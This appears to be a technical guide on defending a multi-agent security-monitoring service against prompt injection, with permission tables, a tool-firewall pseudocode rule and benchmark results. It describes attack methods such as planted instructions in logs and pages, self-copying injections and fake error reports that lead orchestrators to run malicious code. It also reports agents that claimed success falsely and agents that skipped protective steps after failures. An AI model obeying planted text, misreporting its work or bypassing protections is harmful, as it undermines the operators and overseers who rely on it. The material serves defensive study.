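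- Context minimisation: the system turns a user's request into a query and then removes the request from the context, so instructions hidden in it can't shape the answer. This mainly helps against direct injection.

Plan-then-execute and map-reduce suit monitoring best because a monitoring service puts thousands of items through the same few steps and rarely needs to compare their full texts.

### Fixing the plan before reading

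Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate plan-then-execute with an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can change the body of that email, but it can't add a recipient or another call.

In the example service, the correlator would settle its plan using only the type of alert that has arrived. The plan might be to search the logs for the source address, look up the affected machine, look up past cases and write a note. A planted user-agent string in the logs can't add a fifth step, but it could still cause the model to search for a different address and find nothing suspicious. Where possible, the plan should therefore take its search terms from fields that the organisation's own software fills in. *Architecting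 Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a further precaution, checking the finished plan against fixed security rules before any of it runs.

A formal result supports part of this design. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys planted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the twin wouldn't also reveal. Dongol proved, and checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, the system permanently revokes every tool an injection could call.

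The correlator should have no outward-facing tools before it opens its first log, because revoking them later may be too late. If an agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then loses its sending tool, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is revoked. Revoking the tool after the email but before the secret still exposes anything private that the agent already had in memory.

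The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the points at which the model obeys an injection are fixed in advance. It covers leaks to an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It does not cover multi-agent systems or attacks that change something without leaking data, so it offers no assurance against an attack that lifts a block. Dongol also notes that controls that refuse every call would pass the test, so a designer still has to measure whether the agent finishes its work.

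Xiang and colleagues call fixed plans brittle because even a missing software component or a withdrawn interface can stop a plan that cannot adjust. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require an agent to change its plan or its permissions, so good scores there are weak evidence that a system can adapt. Investigations often change direction, for instance when a log search finds an unknown machine. A fixed plan can handle routine alerts, but cases like that have to go to an analyst.

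### Processing each document in isolation

The map-reduce pattern limits how many items one planted text can affect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model instance reads each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the instance reading it to classify it as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by submitting a fake invoice, but it can't affect how other instances judge other files.

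Suppose the extractor in the example service processes 50 items in each context window. If 100 of the day's 10,000 items carry planted text, and each lands in a different batch, 5,000 items, or half the day's intake, are processed in a context that contains planted text. Using a fresh instance for every item reduces that to the 100 planted items, so even if every attack succeeded, the other 9,900 records would come from contexts with no planted text.

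The system then has to combine the results without passing along any instructions they contain. One option is ordinary code that tolerates a few bad inputs, such as a program that flags an address only when three sources report it. Because an attacker can publish three pages, the program needs to count sources that are hard to fake. The other option is a model with tools that receives only checked values, such as numbers or valid addresses.

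Isolation makes some intrusions harder to detect. Someone who tries one password on each of 500 accounts produces 500 ordinary-looking log entries, and no single extractor instance can detect the pattern. The combining step can find it only if the records include the source address and the time. Isolation also doesn't protect the planted item's own record. The tests on security logs showed that a false claim in a log entry can still get that entry labelled benign.

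### The redrawn service

Applying these patterns to the example service means splitting the collector in two and changing every other agent.

| Agent | Tools after the change | What the service loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web collector | Fetch page, write memory | It can't look up a suspicious domain from an internal alert, because the request would reveal it |
| Internal collector | Read feeds and mailbox, read alerts, write memory | It can't open a link in a report to get the details |
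| Extractor | None | It can't compare items or ask for more context |
| Correlator | Search logs, look up asset, look up case, read memory, write memory | It can't follow a lead that its plan doesn't cover |
| Reporter | Read memory, publish briefing | Staff have to warn outside partners themselves, and the briefing has no live links or images |
| Responder | Read memory, change blocking rule, isolate machine | Every change waits for a person |

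The service has six agents and 12 tools, and it now needs 15 of the 72 possible agent-tool pairings. No agent can send email. The web collector works from a staff-maintained list of sites and receives no internal data. The internal collector reads alerts but cannot send anything out. Both collectors store raw text that only the extractor receives.

The extractor becomes a reader agent, a model that reads untrusted text, has no tools and may return only data in a fixed format. Ordinary software passes it one item at a time and stores its answer. The correlator still reads raw log fields, so its notes to the responder also need a fixed format. The reporter publishes only to staff, as in Meta's email example, where an agent with private data may write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

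However the work is divided, the responder still depends on untrusted input, because the addresses it blocks come from logs and reports that outsiders influence. It therefore needs an analyst's approval, and each approval should cover only a particular change to a particular address or machine. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval permits the next message whatever it contains. A planted instruction causes private data to be sent under that approval, and the system then refuses the real reply.

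If the service proposes 40 changes a day and each takes three minutes to check, approval takes two hours of an analyst's time a day, and new blocks take effect later than they do now. Requiring more approvals wouldn't necessarily make the system safer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

### Why extra agents are no defence in themselves

The redrawn service is safer than the original, but not because it has one more agent. Each agent's output becomes another agent's input, so if free text can pass between them, splitting the work only adds steps to an attack. It can even help the attacker, because once an agent has summarised a false claim from an outside source, the claim looks like that agent's own finding.

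Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that planted text could copy itself from agent to agent. Their test system had a document reader followed by agents such as a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer, all running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. They tested 360 pairs of user request and attack for scams, malicious links and manipulated content. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, summarise Lee and Tiwari's success rate with GPT-4o as over 80 per cent.

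When each agent saw only part of the agents' earlier exchange, the success rate of self-copying attacks fell by about 20 per cent, and planted text that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. The stronger model was no safer overall. Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o recognised attacks more often than GPT-3.5 but carried them out more accurately when it complied.

The same researchers simulated towns whose residents, also language-model agents, chatted in random pairs. When the planted text also raised its own importance score in the agents' memories, it spread from one compromised resident to all ten residents of the smallest town in an average of 4.7 rounds, and to all 20 residents of the next smallest in 6.3. Without the higher score, the text soon died out, which suggests that controlling what agents remember matters as much as controlling what they say to each other.

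Triedman and colleagues studied a different weakness, in the coordination between agents. Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that reads progress reports and decides which agent acts next. In the attack, content planted on a page imitated an error report. An agent that read the page faithfully relayed the "error" to the orchestrator, which then had another agent run the attacker's program. No agent needed to recognise or accept an outside instruction, because the request arrived as a status message from another agent in the system.

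The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, though CrewAI ran only with the OpenAI models. They used three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the paper's averages for attacks that began on a web page and, for comparison, for ordinary indirect injection and for an open request from the user to run the malicious program.

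| System | False error report | Ordinary injection | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | Not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed speaking order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

A team testing these systems with ordinary injections would have concluded that they were nearly immune. Setting the order in which agents speak didn't help much, because the agent that could run programs still got a turn and could decide what to run. Plan-then-execute is stricter because it fixes the tool calls themselves.

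Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote one, with a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to proceed.

These models are old, and success rates for current ones are probably lower. The example service also has no tool for running programs. But its responder is in a similar position, because a note that a block is causing a fault gives it a plausible reason to lift the block.

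More recent work on self-spreading attacks is mostly theoretical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* models two classes of agents and calculates how many further agents each compromised one infects on average. An infection dies out when that number is below one. If each compromised agent infects 0.5 agents of its own class and 0.6 of the other, neither class could sustain the infection alone, but together they produce 1.1 new cases for each old one. In the paper's own example, the combined figure is 1.092, and isolating the agents and limiting what persists in their memory cuts it to 0.381.

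The numbers are assumptions, and there appear to be no measured rates for 2026 LLMs. Still, the model shows why an agent without dangerous tools needs attention: it can pass planted text to an agent that has them. In a service with six agents, an infection reaching the responder even once is a greater danger than its continued spread.

### Watching the messages between agents

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that leaves the agents connected and checks their messages to each other for signs of compromise. It represents a multi-agent system as a graph in which each agent is a point and each line is a message channel. After every round of conversation, the software converts the messages into numerical summaries. A graph neural network, a model that learns from both the points and their connections, then estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised.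 Before the next round, the software blocks outgoing messages from the agents flagged as likely compromised.

Most of the tests used quiz questions. The researchers told some agents to mislead the others and measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers. This measure differs from the attack success rate used here. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 agents connected through a central agent answered common-sense questions. About 25 per cent were wrong at the start, and after three rounds 74 per cent were wrong without G-Safeguard and 29 per cent with it. The detector was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked on much larger ones. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of misled agents after three rounds from 51 to 12 per cent.

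The defence did worse against attacks through tools, which are closer to the problem here. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger share of agents misbehaved with the defence than without it in all four layouts tested. In the chain layout, the share rose from 21 to 29 per cent.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard can't prevent the first compromise and can only limit what follows. That is acceptable when agents debate for several rounds and vote on an answer. In the example service, though, a single false note can lead the responder to lift a block, and cutting the correlator's connections afterwards won't restore the block. A false alarm from G-Safeguard would also stop the correlator's findings from reaching anyone. G-Safeguard might still be useful for warning staff, but the responder's approval step has to work without it.

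### One guarded agent or several narrow ones

Researchers disagree about how far to divide the work. Some would put strict controls around one capable agent, while others would use several agents that each do very little. No published test seems to have compared the two designs on the same tasks, so the choice depends on arguments and indirect evidence.

Xiang and colleagues make the best case for a general-purpose agent. Open-ended work needs new plans as facts emerge, and nobody can list in advance every file or log an investigation will require. In their architecture, one component writes a plan and a policy, a second approves them, a third proposes each action and a fourth checks that action against the policy. If a language model has to judge whether a new plan is safe, it receives only a short, structured description, not the raw web page or log. This design offers a single place to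 set rules and inspect decisions, and it avoids the messages between specialist agents that Triedman and colleagues exploited. Dongol's proof also applies to one plan under one monitor, and nobody has yet extended it to a group of agents.

A narrow agent lacks the tools to do much damage if a safety check fails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. Some defences also perform badly in tests. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 576 attack scenarios in AgentDojo's banking environment on each of nine open-weight models. Without defences, attackers hijacked the agents in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text, a common defence, raised the hijacking rate for the most resistant model by about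 one percentage point.

That evidence, from models with at most 32 billion parameters, counts against guards that consist of extra prompt text but not against a policy enforced outside the model, which Xiang and colleagues propose. Their "single agent" also contains several components with separate powers, so the two camps disagree less than it seems. Both want to keep raw untrusted text away from whatever decides which actions to allow.

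Narrow agents are the better default for monitoring. The service handles 10,000 items a day of four familiar kinds, and losing flexibility matters little when each item needs the same treatment as the last. During an unusual incident, however, an analyst wants help following leads that no fixed plan covers. A single guarded agent suits that job, provided that it can only read internal records and report to the analyst, and has no web access or control over the firewall.

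## Restricting which tools each agent may call

Dividing the work among agents lets each one have a short list of tools, which a tool firewall enforces. The model can only propose a call, and the firewall, which is ordinary software outside the agent, decides whether the call runs.

### How a tool firewall decides

In the attack described earlier, the responder read a false note and unblocked the attacker's address. With a tool firewall, the same attempt has a different result.

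1. The responder's model writes a proposed call. It names the blocking-rule tool and gives two arguments, the address and the word "lift".
2. The program that runs the model passes the proposal to the tool firewall and waits.
3. The tool firewall identifies the agent from the login of the program that sent the proposal. It ignores anything the model writes about its own identity.
4. It checks whether the responder may use this tool, whether the arguments are within their limits, whether the responder has read untrusted text, and whether staff have approved this change.
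5. Staff have approved no such change, so the tool firewall refuses the call, logs the attempt and returns a reason to the responder. The block stays.

In pseudocode, the rule is:

```
decide(agent, tool, arguments, session):
    if (agent, tool) is not in the permission table:
        refuse
    if arguments break the limits for (agent, tool):
        refuse
    if session has read untrusted text
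       and tool is on the agent's withdrawal list:
        refuse
    if tool changes a security control:
        request = find change request for (tool, arguments)
        if request is missing, unapproved or out of date:
            refuse
    run the call
```

Because of the first test, the tool firewall refuses any pairing of agent and tool that nobody has listed.

A tool firewall can only check calls that pass through it, so it should hold the passwords for all 12 tools and leave the agents with none. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes Aegis, an open-source tool firewall that works with 14 agent frameworks by modifying the libraries they use to communicate with a model. It can't stop a call made outside those libraries. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

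### The permission table

The undefended service allows 60 agent-tool pairings, but the agents need only 17 of them to do their jobs. The redrawn design removes three of those 17, marked "Removed" in the table, and leaves 14. An empty cell means the tool firewall refuses the call.

| Tool | Collector | Extractor | Correlator | Reporter | Responder | Limit on the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
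| Fetch page | Yes | | | | | Sites on a list that staff maintain |
| Read feeds and mailbox | Yes | | | | | New items only |
| Read alerts | Yes | | | | | New alerts only |
| Search logs | | | Yes | | | One address or machine, seven days at most |
| Look up asset | | | Yes | | | One machine at a time |
| Look up case | | | Yes | | | Cases that share the alert's address or machine |
| Read memory | | Removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Notes that the agent's job needs |
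| Write memory | Yes | Removed | Yes | | | Fixed format for the correlator's notes |
| Publish briefing | | | | Yes | | Staff only, no live links or images |
| Send email | | | | Removed | | No agent has this tool |
| Change blocking rule | | | | | Yes | One exact address, with an approved change request |
| Isolate machine | | | | | Yes | One named machine, with an approved change request |

Splitting the collector in two adds a second permission to write to memory, bringing the redrawn service's total to 15 permissions. The two tools that change network controls accounted for ten permissions in the undefended service and now account for two.

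The pseudocode combines four levels of control. A service can have any of them without the others, and each lets something through.

| Control | What it checks | What still gets through in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tools | Whether this agent may ever call this tool | The responder lifts the attacker's block, since lifting blocks is its job |
| Limits on arguments | Whether the values are within set bounds or come from accepted sources | A call that lifts the block on one valid address |
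| Withdrawal of tools | Whether the agent has read untrusted text in this session | Harm through the tools it keeps |
| Check against trusted records | Whether staff approved exactly this change | A change that an analyst approved by mistake |

### A test on network operations

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed list and a record check with defences that rely on a model. In each of the benchmark's 130 scenarios, an operator gives a model a task, such as diagnosing packet loss, along with a ticket, alert, log extract or chat message. The model then proposes one call to one of six simulated tools. Three read low-risk data, one shows the network's internal layout, one opens an incident ticket and one changes a configuration.

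Forty scenarios are harmless. Another 40 contain a crude planted instruction, such as an order to skip approval, and 40 contain a more plausible one, such as a claim that a manager has already approved the change. In the remaining ten, staff have actually approved the change. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) were each tested on the 80 attack scenarios, giving 240 attack instances. An action counted as unsafe if the call that finally ran changed a configuration without approval or exposed sensitive information about the network.

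| Defence | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Crude attacks | Plausible attacks | Useful actions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 67.50% | 97.50% | 16.67% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.63% | 13.45% | 37.82% | 72.69% |
| Instructions repeated after the untrusted text | 21.67% | 10.83% | 32.50% | 75.00% |
| Untrusted text marked with delimiters | 18.33% | 8.33% | 28.33% | 77.50% |
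| Second model call as judge | 10.00% | 5.00% | 15.00% | 84.58% |
| Fixed list without the configuration tool | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 94.17% |
| Gate that checks approval records | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.17% |

The results for the model-based defences varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With marked text, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 1.25 per cent of attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 48.75 per cent. The judge was a second call to the same model. It saw the task and the proposed tool call but not the planted text. It also couldn't see the approval records, so it couldn't verify that a change had been approved.

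The fixed list banned configuration changes. It still allowed 12 unsafe actions, all of them requests to see the network's layout, because the tool for viewing it was not banned. Restricting only the tools that change things will not prevent this kind of failure. The ban also stopped all 30 attempts at an approved change (ten scenarios with three models). In the example service, a fixed list that denied the responder its blocking tool would prevent the responder from misusing that tool, but also from doing its job.

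The gate looked up a separate approval record. It let a configuration change run only if the record showed approval, an open maintenance window, a change request number, and the same tool, device and configuration as the proposed call. If anything was missing or different, the gate ran a harmless call instead, preferably one that fetched logs. It allowed all 30 approved changes and none of the 240 attacks. Shayoni and colleagues give a 95 per cent upper bound of 1.58 per cent for the rate of attacks allowed. They also tested the gate on 100 records. It rejected the 90 that had one or two wrong fields and accepted the other ten.

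No attack scenario included a valid approval, so any correctly programmed gate would have refused every planted configuration change and produced the zero in the table. The experiment does show that agents can still do useful work behind such a gate. The zero should also carry over to newer models better than the table's other figures, because the gate's decision doesn't depend on how the model reads the planted text.

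One of the result's two main assumptions is that the task has a single step, in which the model reads one text and proposes one call before the run ends. A real correlator searches the logs, reads the result, then decides what to do next, so a harmless first call can bring in planted text that influences the second. The benchmark doesn't test this. A record check on the responder's changes should still work because it doesn't depend on earlier steps, but the agents' other calls have no such protection.

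The other assumption is that the attacker can't alter the approval records. If any agent could write to the change-request system, or if customers could set the status of their own tickets, an attacker could create the approval that the gate looks for. None of the example service's 12 tools writes to the change-request system. An attacker could still get a false claim into the trusted records indirectly, if an analyst believed a false note and opened a change request based on it.

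The benchmark also counts only unsafe tool calls. A model that wrongly called an intrusion harmless and then fetched some logs would pass.

### Limiting the arguments

A permission can be too broad even when it gives the right agent the right tool. If the blocking-rule tool accepts ranges of addresses, one call could lift the blocks on more than 16 million addresses. Requiring a single, correctly formed address prevents that, but an attacker who wants only one address unblocked can still pass this check.

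*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks where a value came from. It marks the arguments that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and gives each a rule about its source. The strictest common rule accepts only values in the user's request. Others also accept values from the user's protected records, or from a sender whom the user named and whose identity the platform has verified. Before the task begins, a model reads the request and other trusted information and adjusts the rules to the task. Ordinary software then records the origin of everything the agent reads and checks that each marked argument's value appears whole in an accepted source, so a trusted text that mentions "notevil.com" doesn't permit "evil.com".

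Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches an argument guarded this way, provided that the platform's origin labels are accurate and the list of harmful arguments is complete. Rewording the planted text can't change the decision on a given value, because the check never interprets the text.

One study compared ROPE with 11 other defences, including Progent. In Progent, a model uses the user's request to write rules that allow or refuse tool calls, and updates them as results come in. One of the study's benchmarks, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in code repositories, shopping and daily life. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the agent completed 46.7 per cent of the tasks when nobody was attacking, and 49.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, attack success fell to 0.3 per cent and the agent still completed 36.7 per cent of the tasks, compared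 with 6.7 per cent with Progent.

When an attack program kept rewording the planted text to beat the defence, ROPE's results barely changed, while more than 12 per cent of attacks beat Progent on two of the models. When attacks were spread over several steps, none beat ROPE, but 8.7 per cent beat Progent with GPT-4o-mini and 15.1 per cent with Qwen3-235B. These figures for Progent come from the developers of a competing system. Progent might do better in a monitoring service, where staff could write its rules by hand for a few fixed jobs.

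Static attacks still succeeded against ROPE 51 times across two benchmarks. In 23 cases the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, so there was no tool call to check. In another 21 the agent sent harmful content to a recipient whom the rules correctly allowed. For example, one user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent the colleague a phishing link from the article. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that the attacker could write. The example service's daily briefing could also carry harmful content to permitted recipients, so the permission table bans live links and images there.

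An origin check would also be a poor guard for the responder. The organisation's own block list is a trusted record that already contains the attacker's address, so a rule that accepts values from that record would let the responder lift the block. The check would also refuse to block a newly reported hostile address that appears only in outside reports, although acting on such reports is much of what the service is for. Similarly, in its own tests, ROPE refused to pay a genuine electricity bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE refused a call with no attack present, 83 failed for this reason.

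Aegis takes a simpler approach and searches the arguments for dangerous content. It extracts all the text from a call, checks it against 22 patterns for threats such as database injection and attempts to reach protected files, and then applies the operator's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Yuan and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in their test and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent.

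The attacks were known types that the researchers had selected themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Aegis would catch new ones. A security team would probably also see false alarms more often. All six came from ordinary database queries with an "or" condition, which analysts write constantly. Analysts also search logs for the text of past attacks, which Aegis looks for. A tool call that unblocks one address contains nothing suspicious, so only the operator's own rules could catch it.

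### Withdrawing tools after untrusted text

The third test in the pseudocode takes tools away from an agent once it has read untrusted text, meaning text a stranger could have written. Dongol's capability monitor formalizes this rule. The monitor keeps a set C of the tools the agent currently holds and allows a call only if the tool is in C. When the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor removes a fixed set R from C. A trusted input, such as an instruction from the user, can add tools to C.

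The monitor meets the conditions of the proof described earlier if R contains every tool an injection could call and no trusted input restores access to any of them. The agent then leaks no more than its twin that never obeys planted text, meaning that if an attacker can tell two secrets apart by watching the agent, they can also do so by watching the twin.

An injection can only take effect after untrusted text has entered the context, and by then the monitor has removed every tool the injection could use. The monitor blocks the injected call, and the attacker sees nothing. The twin can wait during that step and then carry on, so each run of the real agent has a matching run of the twin in which the attacker sees the same things. This argument does not depend on the model's judgement, whereas Dongol finds that marking untrusted text gives no guarantee, since a model that ignores the marks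 leaks just as before.

"Relatively secure" can be a weak standard. Suppose an agent is meant to tell an outsider whether a guessed password is correct, but an injection makes it send the password itself. The basic definition accepts this leak, because for any two passwords, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that rejects it. Withdrawing the tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content satisfies both definitions.

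Withdrawing tools once an agent has read untrusted text doesn't suit the correlator. It reads such text in its first log search and still needs its tools to look up the machine, search past cases and write its note. Withdrawal suits a tool that an agent needs only at the start. For instance, an assistant that helps an analyst with an unusual incident could email a partner organisation to say that an investigation has begun, then lose its email tool when it opens the first log.

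An agent that handles one case after another needs its tools back for each case. Dongol shows that returning them is unsafe while the earlier text is still in the context, because the model may obey it later. The system should return tools only at the start of a new session that carries nothing over from the old one. If the agent can retrieve old notes from memory, as most agents in the example service can, a new session doesn't guarantee this.

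Even a permitted request can leak information. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent is allowed to fetch only one web page, a newsletter. An injection tells it to fetch the newsletter if a secret value is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor refuses any request for the attacker's page, so an attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0. In the redrawn service, only the web collector makes web requests, and it holds no internal data to leak. Visible refusals can also reveal information, so error messages about refused calls shouldn't reach outsiders.

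The proof doesn't cover agents that choose each call as they go, or tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. An injection that can run several steps may overwrite a stored value that a later step of the plan sends, and removing tools alone doesn't prevent that.

### What an agent does after a refusal

An agent that can't complete a step usually looks for another way to finish its task. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Detour Is the Danger* by making protective services fail. Their agents had to back up a file before editing it, scan a report before uploading it, or check access rights before querying a database. The failures were service faults, not refusals by a tool firewall, but a refusal would also stop the agent from completing a step.

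Across 756 runs with seven models, agents skipped the protective step in 84 of the 251 runs where nothing failed. When the researchers aimed faults at the protective service, the agent dropped a required protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when faults were random. The agent still completed its task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a team that measured only task completion would have missed the dropped protection. Telling the agent about the problem didn't reliably help. In a follow-up study, agents kept planning unprotected operations in 68 runs after receiving a genuine negative result from a verification tool.

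If the tool firewall refuses the correlator's log search because it covers too many days, the correlator could narrow the search, or it could skip the search and write a note that the logs show nothing unusual. Writing that note breaks no rule in the permission table, and the responder or an analyst may then rely on it. The note's fixed format should therefore include a field where the tool firewall records whether the search ran.

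The same researchers did 864 further runs. A third had no enforcement, and the rest used either blocking alone or blocking with guidance on a safe alternative. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the runs without enforcement, but blocking alone left many tasks unfinished when the protective service failed. In that situation, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance. The gain was smaller for Qwen Plus, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the guidance.

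A refusal should therefore include what the agent can do next. When the tool firewall in the example service refuses a request to lift a block, it queues the proposal for an analyst and notifies the responder that the proposal is waiting. The tool firewall also has to cover every other way to get the same effect. If a second tool could edit the network firewall's settings, a responder whose request was refused might use that tool instead.

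Approvals can go out of date while a call waits, so the tool firewall should check the record again just before the call runs. In scripted tests across four kinds of application, including payments, Ma, Li and colleagues found that such a recheck stopped all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority.

### When to ask a person

A person can sometimes spot a harmful change that meets every written rule. But approving even one call for each of the 10,000 daily items, at ten seconds each, would take almost 28 hours a day, and reviewers would soon stop reading the approval prompts carefully.

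As a rough calculation, suppose each approval costs £3 in an analyst's time, one proposed change in 1,000 is malicious, and the analyst catches half of those. Approval then pays for itself if a malicious change would cost the organisation more than £6,000. If the analyst is tired and catches only one in ten, the threshold rises to £30,000. Letting an intruder regain control of stolen machines could easily cost more than that. A single log search almost never would, so analysts should spend their attention on approving changes to blocking rules rather than log searches.

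Neither Shayoni and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested how well human reviewers do, so a team has to measure its own catch rate. It can occasionally add harmless test proposals that should be rejected to the queue and count how many the analysts reject.

The information shown to the analyst matters as much as how often the analyst is asked for approval. Aegis pauses the agent for up to five minutes and shows the reviewer the tool, the full arguments and any warning signs. For a blocking rule, the screen should also show the organisation's own record of why staff added the block. The agents' explanation is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have supplied it. In the attack traced earlier, the correlator's note even included a genuine case number.

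Dongol proves that, when each approval covers only one exact call, the agent sends every message the user approves and no others, as long as the model eventually stops obeying planted text. An attacker who can see when the messages arrive may still learn something from their timing.

Attackers can also exploit the queue by triggering hundreds of alerts from different addresses, which can cause hundreds of proposed blocks, and hiding one harmful change among them. A cap on proposals per hour limits their number, but Dongol's work on budgets shows that an injected call can use up the allowance before the legitimate one arrives. It is better to group similar proposals on one screen and always show requests to lift a block separately.

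If two hours of approvals a day are too much for the example service, the first changes to automate are temporary blocks on addresses that belong to no customer or partner, since a mistaken block does little damage and expires by itself. If these make up 30 of the 40 daily changes, the analyst can check the remaining ten in half an hour. Requests to lift a block or isolate a machine should still need the analyst's approval.

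## Screening and holding retrieved text that looks like instructions

A tool firewall can't prevent a wrong judgement, so the service also has to check what its agents read. A screen scans retrieved text for instruction-like structure before any agent with tools sees it. In the example service, the screen sits between the two collectors and the extractor, and it also has to cover the results of the correlator's log searches.

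### From arrival to decision

Each item goes through four steps.

1. Record the source. Software attaches a provenance label, a record of where the item came from and how far the organisation trusts it. For a log entry, the label also lists the fields that a stranger could have filled in, which the inventory already shows. An untouched copy goes into a holding store that no agent can read.
2. Normalise the text. Software converts unusual encodings to plain characters, strips invisible ones and extracts anything a browser wouldn't display. Text that someone has hidden from human readers is suspicious whatever it says.
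3. Screen it. The signs to look for are commands addressed to whoever processes the text, claims of authority (for example, that the security team has already cleared an address) and imitations of system formatting, such as a false end of the log followed by a verdict.
4. Pass, redact, hold or discard the item.

Normalising retrieved text can turn an encoded attack into plain instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a test in which GPT-4o cleaned tool results before an agent read them. When the researchers wrote an attack in Braille characters, GPT-4o noted that the Braille might be dangerous, but it translated the attack into English and left it in the result. The agent then booked the hotel the attacker wanted. The decoded copy should therefore go only to the screen. If the screen flags a passage, software cuts the matching passage from the version that the agents receive.

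| Decision | When it applies | What happens in the example service |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The screen finds nothing | The extractor gets the text and its label |
| Redact | The suspicious passage stands apart from the rest | A marker replaces the passage, and the extractor gets the remainder |
| Hold | The suspicious passage is mixed up with facts that matter | The item waits for an analyst, and the briefing lists its source and arrival time |
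| Discard | The item repeats one that an analyst has already judged hostile | The agents never see it, but software counts it and keeps the raw copy |

Alerts are an exception, because a log entry with a planted command records an attack and holding it would help the attacker. The service should remove the command, pass on the rest of the alert and raise its priority.

### Genuine reports are full of commands

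Screening is harder for a monitoring system than for an office assistant. An email telling an office assistant to forward a password stands out among invitations and invoices, but a monitoring system retrieves security advisories, which consist largely of instructions to install an update, disable a service or block a list of addresses. Articles about prompt injection also quote the attacks they describe, which is why most of the initial matches in Google's search of the public web were harmless.

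Filters that use a language model often check whether an instruction is related to the user's task. The filter in *Indirect Prompt Injections* works this way. It flagged a genuine bill as unsafe, although the bill only requested payment by bank transfer and the user had asked the agent to pay it. The few attacks it missed on the InjecAgent benchmark were instructions that fit the surrounding text, such as a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions.

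Checking whom a command is meant for is more useful than checking its topic, because an attacker can easily stay on topic when the monitoring service already lifts blocks and marks addresses as harmless. "Administrators should install the update" is meant for the people who run a product, and the extractor can record it as a fact about the advisory. A sentence telling whoever processes the page to record an address as harmless is meant for the service. The screen should also flag any outside text that makes claims about the organisation's own decisions, since a vendor has no reason to say in an advisory that the organisation's security team has approved a change.

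An attacker can put a command in quotation marks, so the marks don't show that it is harmless. The screen can redact quoted attacks along with live ones, because the extractor rarely needs the exact wording to record that a report describes an injection campaign.

### What reviewers find in the queue

Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 items are hostile, and the screen catches 95 per cent of hostile items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

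- Hostile items held: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless items held: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Hostile share of the queue: 9.5 ÷ 109.4 = 8.7 per cent

Only about 9 per cent of the held items are hostile, even though the detector's figures sound excellent. After a few weeks of mostly false alarms, some analysts will release nearly everything unread. Reviewing the queue at three minutes an item takes five and a half hours a day, on top of the two hours for approving changes to network controls. The screen still misses one hostile item every two days.

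The share of held text that is hostile depends far more on the false-alarm rate and the number of attacks than on the catch rate. The catch rate is 95 per cent throughout the table.

| Hostile items a day | Harmless items wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Hostile share of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
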